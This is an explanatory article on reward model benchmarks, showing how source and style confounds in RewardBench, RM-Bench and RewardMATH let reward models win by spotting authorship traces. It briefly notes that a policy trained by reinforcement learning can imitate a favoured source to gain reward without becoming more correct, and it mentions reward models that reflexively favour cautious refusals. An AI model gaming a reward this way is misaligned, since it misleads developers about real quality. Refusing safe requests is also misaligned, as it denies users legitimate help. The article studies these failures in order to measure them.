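# Correctness and source detection in reward model benchmarks

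## How reward models are tested on pairs of answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. Researchers test reward models on preference benchmarks, in which each prompt comes with a "chosen" answer, which should get the higher score, and one or more "rejected" answers. In some benchmarks, the chosen answers come from one source, such as human experts, and the rejected ones from another, such as a language model. A reward model can then do well by recognizing signs of an answer's source, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and its final score doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

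### What a reward model is for

People can usually say which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind the first ChatGPT, uses these preferences. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements on pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, which stands in for the human judges.

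*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses of reward models. In rejection sampling, developers draw many answers from a language model and train on those with the best scores. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model drafts N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and measure how well that language model performs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this prohibitively expensive. Benchmarks of ready-made answers are a less expensive way to evaluate reward models.

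### Training on pairs

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Each training example, like each benchmark example, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, it stays positive whatever the score. For a prompt x and two answers, the formula is then:

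$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by its numerator gives the second, which shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score on its own carries no information about quality.

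Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss, or penalty, for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If the chosen answer scores 1.2 higher than the other, the loss is 0.26. If it scores 1.2 lower, the loss is 1.46. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

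The loss does not take into account why an answer was chosen. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the origin of the rejected answers determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. The rejected answers might come from the same language model as the chosen ones, from an earlier version of it, or from human writers. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer or more polite, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length and politeness. Developers can also train on pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. As Lambert notes, the result is still a Bradley-Terry model with the same loss, so it may still learn to reward other differences between the two answers.

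### Scoring an item

Suppose an item asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The chosen answer is 2 hours 25 minutes, and the rejected answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. An imaginary reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.6. The model wins the item because it scored the chosen answer higher. The Bradley-Terry formula would turn the gap of 1.2 into a 77% probability that the chosen answer is preferred, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the benchmark result, so a gap of 0.01 would also have won. Reward accuracy is the share of items that a model wins.

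The formal definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a win. Other researchers count it as a loss, which can lower accuracy a lot. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for generated video and marked ties as wrong. One model, LiFT, gave equal scores on 61% of pairs and had an average accuracy of 19.5%, which looks far worse than guessing. With half credit for ties, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

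With one rejected answer, a model that scores answers at random wins half its items, so chance is 50%. With three rejected answers, the chosen one has to beat them all, and chance falls to 25% because each of the four is equally likely to score highest. In general, chance is one divided by the number of answers. Malik and colleagues use the four-answer format for most of their benchmark, partly because it leaves more room between the scores of a strong model and a guessing one. The format is also less forgiving. If the train question had two more wrong answers, scored 0.9 and 2.1, the imaginary model would still win two of its three comparisons but lose the item. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that reports accuracy both ways, calls the four-answer version stricter for this reason.

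Small subsets make chance blurry. On 46 pairs, random scores will often land anywhere between about 36% and 64%.

### Where the pairs in RewardBench come from

The first benchmark built for reward models of this kind was RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) present in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Its core holds 2,985 pairs in four sections: 358 in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. The team had little human preference data to draw on. For most subsets it assembled pairs by semi-automatic means, largely from existing datasets, and then checked them by hand. Sorted by how the two answers came to differ, the pairs look like this:

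| Kind of pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model against weak model (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 70B or Tülu 2 70B | Alpaca 7B, Guanaco 13B or Davinci-003 | 290 |
| High rating against low rating (MT Bench) | Various models, rated 7 to 10 | Various models, rated 1 to 6 | 105 |
| Instruction followed against instruction missed (LLMBar) | Answer that does what the prompt asks | Answer that does not, often in a similar style | 419 |
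| Suitable against unsuitable response to a sensitive prompt | Mostly model-written | Mostly model-written | 740 |
| Human solution against faulty model solution (mathematics) | Human reference solution | Incorrect solution from a version of GPT-4 | 447 |
| Correct code against buggy code (six languages) | Working program | Program with a bug | 984 |

The AlpacaEval pairs are the simplest example of the method. AlpacaEval is a public collection of chatbot answers that gives each chatbot a win rate against a reference model. In the easiest subset, the chosen answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, which has a win rate of 97.7%, and the rejected answers came from Alpaca 7B, which has a win rate of 26.5%. People then read the pairs and removed those where, for instance, the chosen answer was wrong. Each answer was therefore first labeled according to which model wrote it, and its content was checked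 afterward. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer in all 100 remaining pairs.

Earlier research had found that reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that chosen answers would be similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. In one AlpacaEval subset, the two chatbots' answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters, and more than ten reward models still scored above 90%. Length is therefore unlikely to explain those scores, but any other difference between the two chatbots could.

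In LLMBar's adversarial subsets, by contrast, which supply 319 of the 419 pairs, the rejected answer often responds to a slightly different instruction. The two answers can read much alike, but only one does what the prompt asked. The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on the Chat section and 31.3% on the largest of these adversarial subsets, well below chance. Many of the code pairs are even more alike, differing by only one or two tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

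In the Safety section, the cautious answer should win in 490 pairs, usually because it declines a dangerous request. In the other 250, the prompt only sounds dangerous and the helpful answer should win. A reward model that always scored the more cautious answer higher would get about 66% of the section right. The 250 pairs are meant to detect this pattern, and some of the models the team tested showed it.

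The overall score is a weighted average of the section scores. Within Reasoning, mathematics gets extra weight so that it counts as much as code. A fifth section of about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets counts half as much as the others.

Lambert and colleagues wanted pairs with "subtle, but verifiable reasons" for ranking one answer above the other, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. They argue that a good reward model should choose correctly every time on such pairs. The code pairs fit this description well, since a program either works or fails. In the hardest MT Bench subset, though, most pairs differed in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and the team accepted a ranking if there was some reason for it, without deciding which answer was right. They also warn that the formats in areas such as reasoning may contain spurious correlations, which are features that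 accompany the right answer without making it right.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Lambert contrasts a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish with a request for the name of the president of the United States. Two chatbots can both write decent goldfish poems, and which is better depends on the reader, but the question about the president has a right answer.

Benchmarks also label answers by either correctness or preference. A correctness label records that an answer passed some check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known solution, while a preference label records that somebody liked one answer more than another. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark with a separate part for each. The preference part has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from existing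 tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from one language model, some right and some wrong.

Style plays a different part in each half. Lambert describes the preference stage of training as largely about style. If Arena users like headings and a friendly tone, a reward model that rewards them is predicting votes correctly, which is what the preference half measures. On a correctness benchmark, rewarding them is a fault whenever it lifts a wrong answer above a right one. Frick and colleagues included a naive baseline that judges answers by verbosity, and it averaged 46% on correctness, slightly worse than guessing. *RMGAP* goes further towards preference, since each prompt expresses a preference and the chosen answer is the one that fits it.

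Frick and colleagues connect the two kinds of label by assuming that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That may hold for experts with time to check, but it is less likely to hold for website visitors or paid raters. Because paid raters often disagree among themselves, Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%, compared with 100% on a sound correctness benchmark.

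The two kinds of benchmark rank reward models in much the same order. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two halves of the Frick benchmark had a correlation of 0.93. This is limited evidence that the two halves measure the same ability, because better reward models tend to be better at many things at once, and a correlation between total scores does not show which feature of the answers produced them.

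Both kinds of benchmark are in current use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports results on both halves of the Frick benchmark and on JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs are labeled for objective correctness. RewardBench is mainly a correctness benchmark, so the authorship of its answers matters. If it were meant only to predict what people like, an author's typical style could fairly count in choosing between answers.

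### When the two answers have different authors

ArmoRM, the best open reward model in the 2024 RewardBench results, scored 97.3% on Reasoning and 96.9% on Chat. However, a reward model can still pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) documents this in generative reward models, which write a justification along with their verdict. Even strong models such as GPT-5 sometimes picked the right answer but gave a flawed justification, although more capable models did so less often. An ordinary reward model returns only a number, so it provides no justification to check.

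In newer benchmarks, some models still write more of the chosen answers and others more of the rejected ones. Among the 1,331 pairs of *LegalRewardBench* (2026), strong commercial models wrote a larger share of the chosen answers, and medium-sized models appear more often among the rejected ones. Li and colleagues found that in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between generated videos, the identities of the two generators alone predict 74.1% of the labels. This is partly because some generators make better videos and people vote accordingly, but a reward model could reach the same accuracy just by recognising the generators.

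Text benchmarks have the same ambiguity when the two answers in a pair come from different authors. A reward model may score GPT-4 Turbo's answer above Alpaca's, or a human solution above a machine's faulty one, because of what makes the answer correct or because of features that reveal who wrote it.

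## When the source of an answer stands in for its correctness

### Correctness, source and style

An answer is correct if it meets the standard its prompt sets, for example by giving the right total for a sum or a program that passes its tests. The answer's source is the person or language model that wrote it, and does not affect whether it is correct. Style covers the features of the text that can change without affecting correctness, such as length, headings and phrasing.

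*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The first answer correctly names quantum superposition. The second incorrectly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The third repeats the mistake and adds a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. Introducing the error lowered the score by 0.01, while adding the clause raised it by 0.19 without correcting the error. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and incorrect answers in most of RM-Bench, so style and correctness can vary while the source stays fixed.

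A reward model receives a prompt and an answer without the author's name, so it can respond to the source only through traces in the text. Most of these traces are stylistic, but content can also reveal the author if a language model tends to make a particular kind of mistake. Source detection means ranking answers by these traces rather than by correctness. It becomes possible when the source is a confound, meaning that it varies with correctness in the test set.

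### Exploitable and exploited

A benchmark is exploitable if a rule that uses only traces of authorship would score well on it. A reward model exploits the benchmark if it ranks the answers by those traces. Researchers can establish that a benchmark is exploitable without running a reward model, but to show that a reward model exploits it, they need that model's scores on pairs where the traces of authorship favor the incorrect answer.

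The same distinction came up earlier in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On some datasets, models that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance, because the people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in their choice of words. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models that see both sentences rely on those clues. On one dataset, their model reached 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They then rewrote 300 premises by hand so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the clues would have kept its old answers and been wrong. Theirs was right 76% to 90% of the time on five of the six kinds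 of label change, but only 42% of the time when the label went from "neither" to "implies". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that strong clues in a dataset show that a model might be ignoring the premise, but don't prove that it is.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of test by replacing one part of the input with the same part of another example chosen at random. A model that uses that part should usually change its verdict. Across ten datasets, reliance on the clues depended on the data and the task. As GPT-3's prompt included more worked examples, its accuracy on the ordinary test rose but it became less attentive, so a higher score can accompany more reliance on a shortcut.

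The comparison with reward models is imperfect. The inference models learned from training data that contained the same clues as the test data, whereas developers usually train reward models on pairs from outside the benchmark. So a reward model can exploit the source of an answer only if it has picked up a suitable preference elsewhere.

### A toy benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 100 arithmetic questions, each with a correct answer written by a person and an incorrect answer written by a language model. A perfect checker scores answers only by working out the arithmetic. A pure source detector can't do arithmetic, but it gives a higher score to the answer that looks human-written. Both score the correct answer higher in all 100 pairs. A larger benchmark of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because both would still score 100%.

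If we add 100 pairs with the roles swapped, so that the language model is right and the person is wrong, the checker also ranks these correctly, while the source detector gets every one wrong. The table also includes a reward model that guesses and one that checks correctness on 60% of pairs and relies on the source for the other 40%.

| Reward model | Human answer correct (100 pairs) | Model answer correct (100 pairs) | All 200 pairs |
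|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pure source detector, favours human text | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks 60%, otherwise favours human text | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The source detector's overall score depends on the mix of pairs. With 90 original pairs and 10 swapped ones, it would score 90%, so a few swapped pairs in a large benchmark do little to reveal it unless somebody reports accuracy on those pairs separately.

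### The crossed design

A test with both kinds of pair crosses source with correctness. In an aligned pair, the correct answer comes from the source that the reward model favours. In an opposed pair, the incorrect answer does. Let A⁺ be the accuracy on aligned pairs and A⁻ the accuracy on opposed pairs. Their mean is a source-balanced score, B, and half their difference is the pull of the source, S:

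$$B = \frac{A^+ + A^-}{2} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{A^+ - A^-}{2}$$

So A⁺ = B + S and A⁻ = B − S. The perfect checker has a balanced score of 100% and no pull. The pure source detector has a balanced score of 50%, the same as the guesser, and a pull of 50 points. The reward model in the last row has a balanced score of 80% and a pull of 20 points.

Suppose a reward model decides a share k of the pairs by correctness, a share s by source, and the remaining share g at random. Then A⁺ = k + s + g/2 and A⁻ = k + g/2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s = A⁺ − A⁻, which is twice the pull. Since the three shares sum to 1, adding the equations gives k = A⁺ + A⁻ − 1. These formulas recover the 40% and 60% used to construct the last row of the table.

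Real reward models don't divide up the pairs like this. They return one number that reflects many features at once, and a version of the formulas in log-odds fits that better. The log-odds of an accuracy A are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, ln(A / (1 − A)), or logit(A) for short:

$$q = \frac{\text{logit}(A^+) + \text{logit}(A^-)}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{\text{logit}(A^+) - \text{logit}(A^-)}{2}$$

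The formulas assume that correctness adds the same amount, q, to the gap between the two scores in every pair, and that the source adds d to that gap in every aligned pair and subtracts d in every opposed pair. They also assume that everything else affecting the gap varies at random, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, with the same spread in both groups. The accuracy is then 1/(1 + e^−(q+d)) on aligned pairs and 1/(1 + e^−(q−d)) on opposed pairs, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. Both q and d are in units set by the spread of the random variation, not in reward points.

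The log-odds version matters most near the top of the scale, where accuracy has little room to rise. With a source effect of d = 1, a reward model with no checking ability (q = 0) would score 73% on aligned pairs and 27% on opposed ones, a pull of 23 points. A strong checker (q = 3) would score 98% and 88%, a pull of only 5 points, although the source shifts its log-odds just as much. The formulas fail at 0% or 100%, where the log-odds are infinite. The usual fix is to add half a win and half a loss to each count.

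RM-Bench is a published benchmark that crosses correctness with style. GPT-4o rewrote each answer so that it exists in three forms: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every form of the correct answer with every form of the incorrect one gives nine accuracies per reward model. Liu and colleagues average them into "easy" pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" pairs, where the styles match, and "hard" pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the style bias as aligned with correctness in the easy pairs and opposed to it in the hard pairs. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. The plain mean of its easy and hard accuracies is 67.8%, while their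 log-odds midpoint is 72.7%, which is closer to the 74.7% measured on normal pairs.

### When opposed pairs are harder

Both versions of the formulas also assume that aligned and opposed pairs are equally hard to check. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. The paper studies language models that judge by comparing two answers and voting for one. Earlier research had found that such judges favour their own answers, even wrong ones. But a judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds that question hard, and it may misjudge any answer to it, whatever the source.

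To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues replaced each judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges supported these substitutes almost as strongly as their own answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The amount remaining varied by judge. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B had put an average probability of 21.4% on its own wrong answers, and none of this preference remained after the comparison. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average was 54.1%, and 20 percentage points remained, but this result is based on only 20 wrong answers.

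The reduction of about 90% doesn't carry over directly to the pull, S, because Roytburg and colleagues started from the support that judges gave to their own wrong answers, which includes ordinary errors. A judge that guessed would score 50% on that measure, but its pull would be zero because it would make just as many errors on aligned pairs as on opposed pairs. But S is still too large whenever the opposed pairs are harder for reasons unrelated to the source.

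Using the same questions for both sources removes much of this problem. For every question, researchers would collect a right and a wrong answer from each source, then compare the right human answer with the wrong model answer, and the right model answer with the wrong human one. RM-Bench does the equivalent for style by presenting every answer in all three forms. Human and model mistakes may still differ, for example if people make subtler ones.

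### Preferences that lower the score

A source preference can also lower a reward model's score. In the original toy benchmark, every correct answer is human, so all 100 pairs are opposed for a reward model that favours text by language models. If it checks 40% of them and chooses by source on the rest, it scores 40%, which is below chance even though it has some real ability. Source preferences can also distort rankings. A reward model that checks 70% of pairs and otherwise favours language-model text would score 70%, while one that checks only 20% and otherwise favours human text would score 100%.

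Researchers therefore have to guess which source a reward model favours before they can call a pair aligned. A negative S means that they guessed wrong and the reward model favours the other source, but the size of S still gives the strength of the preference. RM-Bench has an example of this for style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones, so it did better when the correct answer was the plainer of the two.

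Three of the reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested scored 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% on RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs, in which humans wrote every correct solution. Guessing would nearly always give between 45% and 55%, so these models consistently rated the wrong solutions higher. *AceMath* (2024) notes that the human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, and suggests that this may partly explain why other reward models score above 95%. The same difference would give a very low score to a reward model that rates detailed solutions higher.

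Such a score doesn't prove a source preference, though, because something other than authorship can evidently produce very lopsided results. The reward model that scored 4.3% also scored 0.6% on the C++ programs and 100% on the Python ones, where the correct and the faulty program are often almost identical.

### Three hard cases

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that people often skip steps in their solutions. Whether that counts as style depends on the standard of correctness. If a solution is correct whenever its final answer is right, a skipped step is a matter of style, because filling it in wouldn't change the label. If the task is to prove a theorem, a missing step may be a gap that the reward model should penalize. Even under the first standard, a low score may reflect uncertainty about whether the solution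 is right rather than a bias against human writing, because a skipped step leaves less to check.

A strong language model presents a different difficulty because it is right more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 language models judge their own answers against those of seven others, on tasks with checkable solutions. In pairs of answers to mathematics problems where exactly one was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. A judge that does little checking could produce both figures. If a strong model is right in 95 of 100 such pairs, a judge that always chooses that model's answer will be right in those 95 pairs and wrong in the other five.

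The source is legitimate evidence for somebody who can't check either answer, and who therefore does well to trust the more reliable author. For this reason, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) counts a judge's scores for its own answers as self-preference only to the extent that they exceed "gold" judgements of the answers' quality. But knowing the source helps little in the main uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, every draft comes from the same language model, so the source can't help to pick the best one. In reinforcement learning, the language model can learn to imitate the favoured source and earn higher rewards without being right more often. Partly for this reason, Frick and colleagues drew all their answers to a prompt from a single model. The errors are then the kind that occur in real use, and the pairs avoid confounds that researchers can introduce by constructing them.

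In the last case, a judge favours familiar text without identifying its author. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges rated low-perplexity answers higher, whether or not they had written them. Models can easily predict their own text, so this bias could look like self-recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had instead linked self-preference to recognition, after finding that the two rise together. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own programs among the answers they could predict most easily. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found only a weak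 correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a related bias in reward models. It tested ten of them on single-word answers, and most gave higher scores to more common words, even when the prompt asked for the worst thing.

Whether a judge recognises an author or merely finds the text familiar, the problem for a benchmark is the same, because the judge ranks answers by traces of who wrote them. Familiarity can also carry information about correctness, since a false step in a calculation is often surprising. The crossed design can help to separate the two, because the judge will get opposed pairs wrong if familiarity follows the author and right if it follows correctness.

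### From separable sources to a misleading score

The argument that a benchmark fails to measure correctness because its answers can be separated by source depends on five premises, and each is open to objection.

1. The correct and the incorrect answers have different authors. This is often true of only part of a benchmark. RewardBench's mathematics pairs fit the description, but in many of its instruction-following pairs the two answers have a similar style and may come from the same model. The argument has to proceed subset by subset.

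2. The text reveals the author. Two authors can write alike, especially after editing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defends its pairs on these grounds, reporting that chosen and rejected answers share many words and that reward models' preferences survive paraphrasing. The overlap was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, however, which leaves plenty of room for differences. Training a classifier to tell the two sides apart would be a more direct test.

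3. The reward model responds to these traces. An exploitable benchmark doesn't establish this, as the research on natural language inference showed. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, in *reWordBench*, found that small changes to the input can push reward accuracy below chance. That demonstrates sensitivity to the surface of a text, but not to its author. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured sensitivity to the styles of particular language models more directly and found a small average effect.

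4. The response changes which answer wins. A perfect checker with a slight taste for human text would still score 100% on the toy benchmark, and would deserve to. A preference for the other source would cost a weaker reward model wins. Scores on aligned pairs alone can't reveal how many wins depended on the source.

5. Wins that depend on the source say nothing about the ability to recognise a correct answer. A defender of the benchmark can reply that the source is sometimes good evidence, or that a distorted score can still put reward models in the right order. The reply about order works only if the source pulls all of them about equally. On RM-Bench, style pulled Skywork's reward model and SOLAR in opposite directions, and if the same is true of source, the benchmark's ranking will partly reflect which authors each reward model happens to favour.

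## Human solutions against model errors in RewardBench mathematics

In RewardBench's mathematics subset, people wrote every correct solution and a version of GPT-4 wrote every incorrect one, so source and correctness always go together. The subset has only 447 pairs, but Lambert and colleagues give mathematics and code equal weight, so each mathematics pair counts 2.2 times as much as a code pair. Other researchers have since rebuilt the subset, changing who wrote the correct and incorrect solutions, and their results show how much of a high score depends on the solutions' source.

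### One problem, two solutions

The problems are high-school exercises from MATH500, a public test set that comes with human-written solutions. The incorrect solutions come from PRM800K, a dataset in which people graded about 800,000 individual steps of model-written solutions. A base version of GPT-4, which hadn't yet gone through RLHF, wrote these solutions.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reproduce one of the pairs. The problem asks for the smallest positive whole number k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution has two steps. It factorises 240 as 2⁴ · 3 · 5, then states that k must be at least 2² · 3² · 5², which is 900. It doesn't explain why. (In a cube, every prime has an exponent divisible by three, so the exponents 4, 1 and 1 have to rise to 6, 3 and 3.)

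GPT-4's solution has eight steps, is written in the first person, and includes a factor tree and an explanation of the rule about exponents. However, it splits 60 into 2 × 15, which loses a factor of two, and it ends with the wrong answer, 225.

A reader can find the mistake by checking the arithmetic, but can also tell the two solutions apart without checking it, from the number of steps, the use of "I" or the multiplication sign, which is a dot in one and a cross in the other. The incorrect solution is also better explained, so a reader who values clear working might prefer it.

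Human solutions are typically shorter, averaging 219 tokens compared with 407 for the machine-written ones, partly because people do some of the working in their heads.

### Scores in mathematics and in code

The code pairs are a useful comparison. The two programs in a pair often differ by only a token or two, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, so a reward model can't pick the correct one by its author's style.

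Three results from 2024 show how differently reward models scored on the two kinds of pair. Mathematics and code each make up half of the Reasoning score, so the average code score can be calculated from the Reasoning and mathematics scores.

| Reward model | Mathematics | Code (average) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4-0125, used as a judge | 76.3% | 97.5% | 86.9% |
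| Ray2333's Mistral-7B reward model | 55.7% | 92.1% | 73.9% |

The three models' scores span 43 points on mathematics but only about five on code. ArmoRM got six of the 447 mathematics pairs wrong, while the Mistral model did barely better than guessing. On code, ArmoRM scored from about 92% to 98% depending on the programming language. All three models could usually spot a small bug, so a general inability to notice details doesn't explain the gap on mathematics.

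GPT-4's lower score may partly reflect a preference for its own family's writing, since judges sometimes favour their own text, but models outside that family have similar trouble. The Mistral model did worse. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from another company, scored 78.7% on Reasoning, so it could have matched GPT-4's 76.3% on mathematics only if its code score was as low as 81%.

Wrong labels are another possibility. Kim and colleagues (2024) mention findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, but that rate probably doesn't carry over to the 447 pairs. The annotations grade individual steps, and a solution that ends with the wrong answer is still wrong if somebody misgraded a step in the middle. If a fifth of the pairs were mislabelled, a perfect checker would score only 80%, close to GPT-4's result, and ArmoRM could reach 98.7% only by using some other cue.

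That leaves the difficulty of the mathematics and the traces of authorship. Researchers can't separate these using scores on the original pairs, so they have to change who wrote the solutions and see whether the scores change.

### RewardMATH

Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark of 483 problems. To make the correct solutions more like the incorrect ones, the team had GPT-4 rewrite the human solutions step by step. They also replaced RewardBench's single incorrect solution to each problem with nine, written by several language models. A reward model gets a problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, so chance accuracy is 10%.

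The team also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit. A correct solution earns 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The final score is the average over all problems.

*AceMath* contrasts results above 95% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs with results of around 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project had been among the best on the original pairs, but on RewardMATH it ranked below Beaver-7B, which had been the worst. InternLM2-7B ranked first on RewardMATH.

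Most language models used as judges scored close to zero, except those in the GPT-4 family. The judges marked each solution separately and often gave all ten the same mark. This scoring doesn't count a tie as a win, so the results partly reflect how coarse the marks were.

Kim and colleagues (2024) conclude that RewardBench's original mathematics subset misrepresents how robust reward models are. But RewardMATH changed both who wrote the solutions and how many competing solutions there were, and the second change alone would have lowered the scores.

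### What nine rivals do to a score

Suppose a reward model ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one 95% of the time. If nine such comparisons were independent, it would get all nine right with a probability of 0.95⁹, or 63%. Its score would fall by 32 points even though it was no worse at comparing two solutions. Under the same assumption, a score of 30% would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of 87.5%, since 0.875⁹ is about 0.30. A fall in score from 95% to 30% would then reflect a drop of only 7.5 points in pairwise accuracy.

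The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same correct solution. A reward model that gives that solution an unusually low score will probably lose several comparisons at once, and one that gives it a high score may win them all. A model that scores solutions at random wins each comparison half the time. It wins all nine 10% of the time, compared with only 0.2% if the comparisons were independent.

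Kim and colleagues (2025) tested real reward models against one rival and against nine from the same pool of authors, so their results can be used to check this. InternLM2-7B won 75.1% of comparisons with one rival. If the nine comparisons were independent, it would beat all nine rivals about 8% of the time, but it did so 37.3% of the time. Other models that scored between 20% and 34% against nine rivals won about 61% to 74% of comparisons with one.

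A RewardMATH score of 30% therefore probably corresponds to a pairwise accuracy in the low seventies. This is a drop of more than 20 points from 95%, much smaller than the drop in raw scores but about three times the drop calculated by assuming independence.

### Changing one side at a time

The 2024 paper also paired the correct solutions from each benchmark with the incorrect ones from the other. It concluded that both the choice of solutions and the number of competing solutions matter. The 2025 paper tested 14 reward models on 16 versions of the benchmark. Five of these versions are enough to separate the changes that RewardMATH combined. The correct solution is either the human one or a rewrite by GPT-4o. The incorrect solution comes either from base GPT-4, as in RewardBench, or from a pool of eleven other language models, including GPT-4o.

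| Reward model | Human v. base GPT-4 | Rewrite v. base GPT-4 | Human v. one from pool | Rewrite v. one from pool | Rewrite v. nine from pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 87.8% | 73.4% | 67.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 66.4% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% | 7.0% |
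| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 59.4% |

Rewriting the correct solutions lowered InternLM2-7B's score from 94.9% to 79.3%, although the problems and the incorrect solutions stayed the same. Drawing the incorrect solution from the pool lowered it by another four points. Adding eight more incorrect solutions then lowered it by 38 points, about two-thirds of the total drop.

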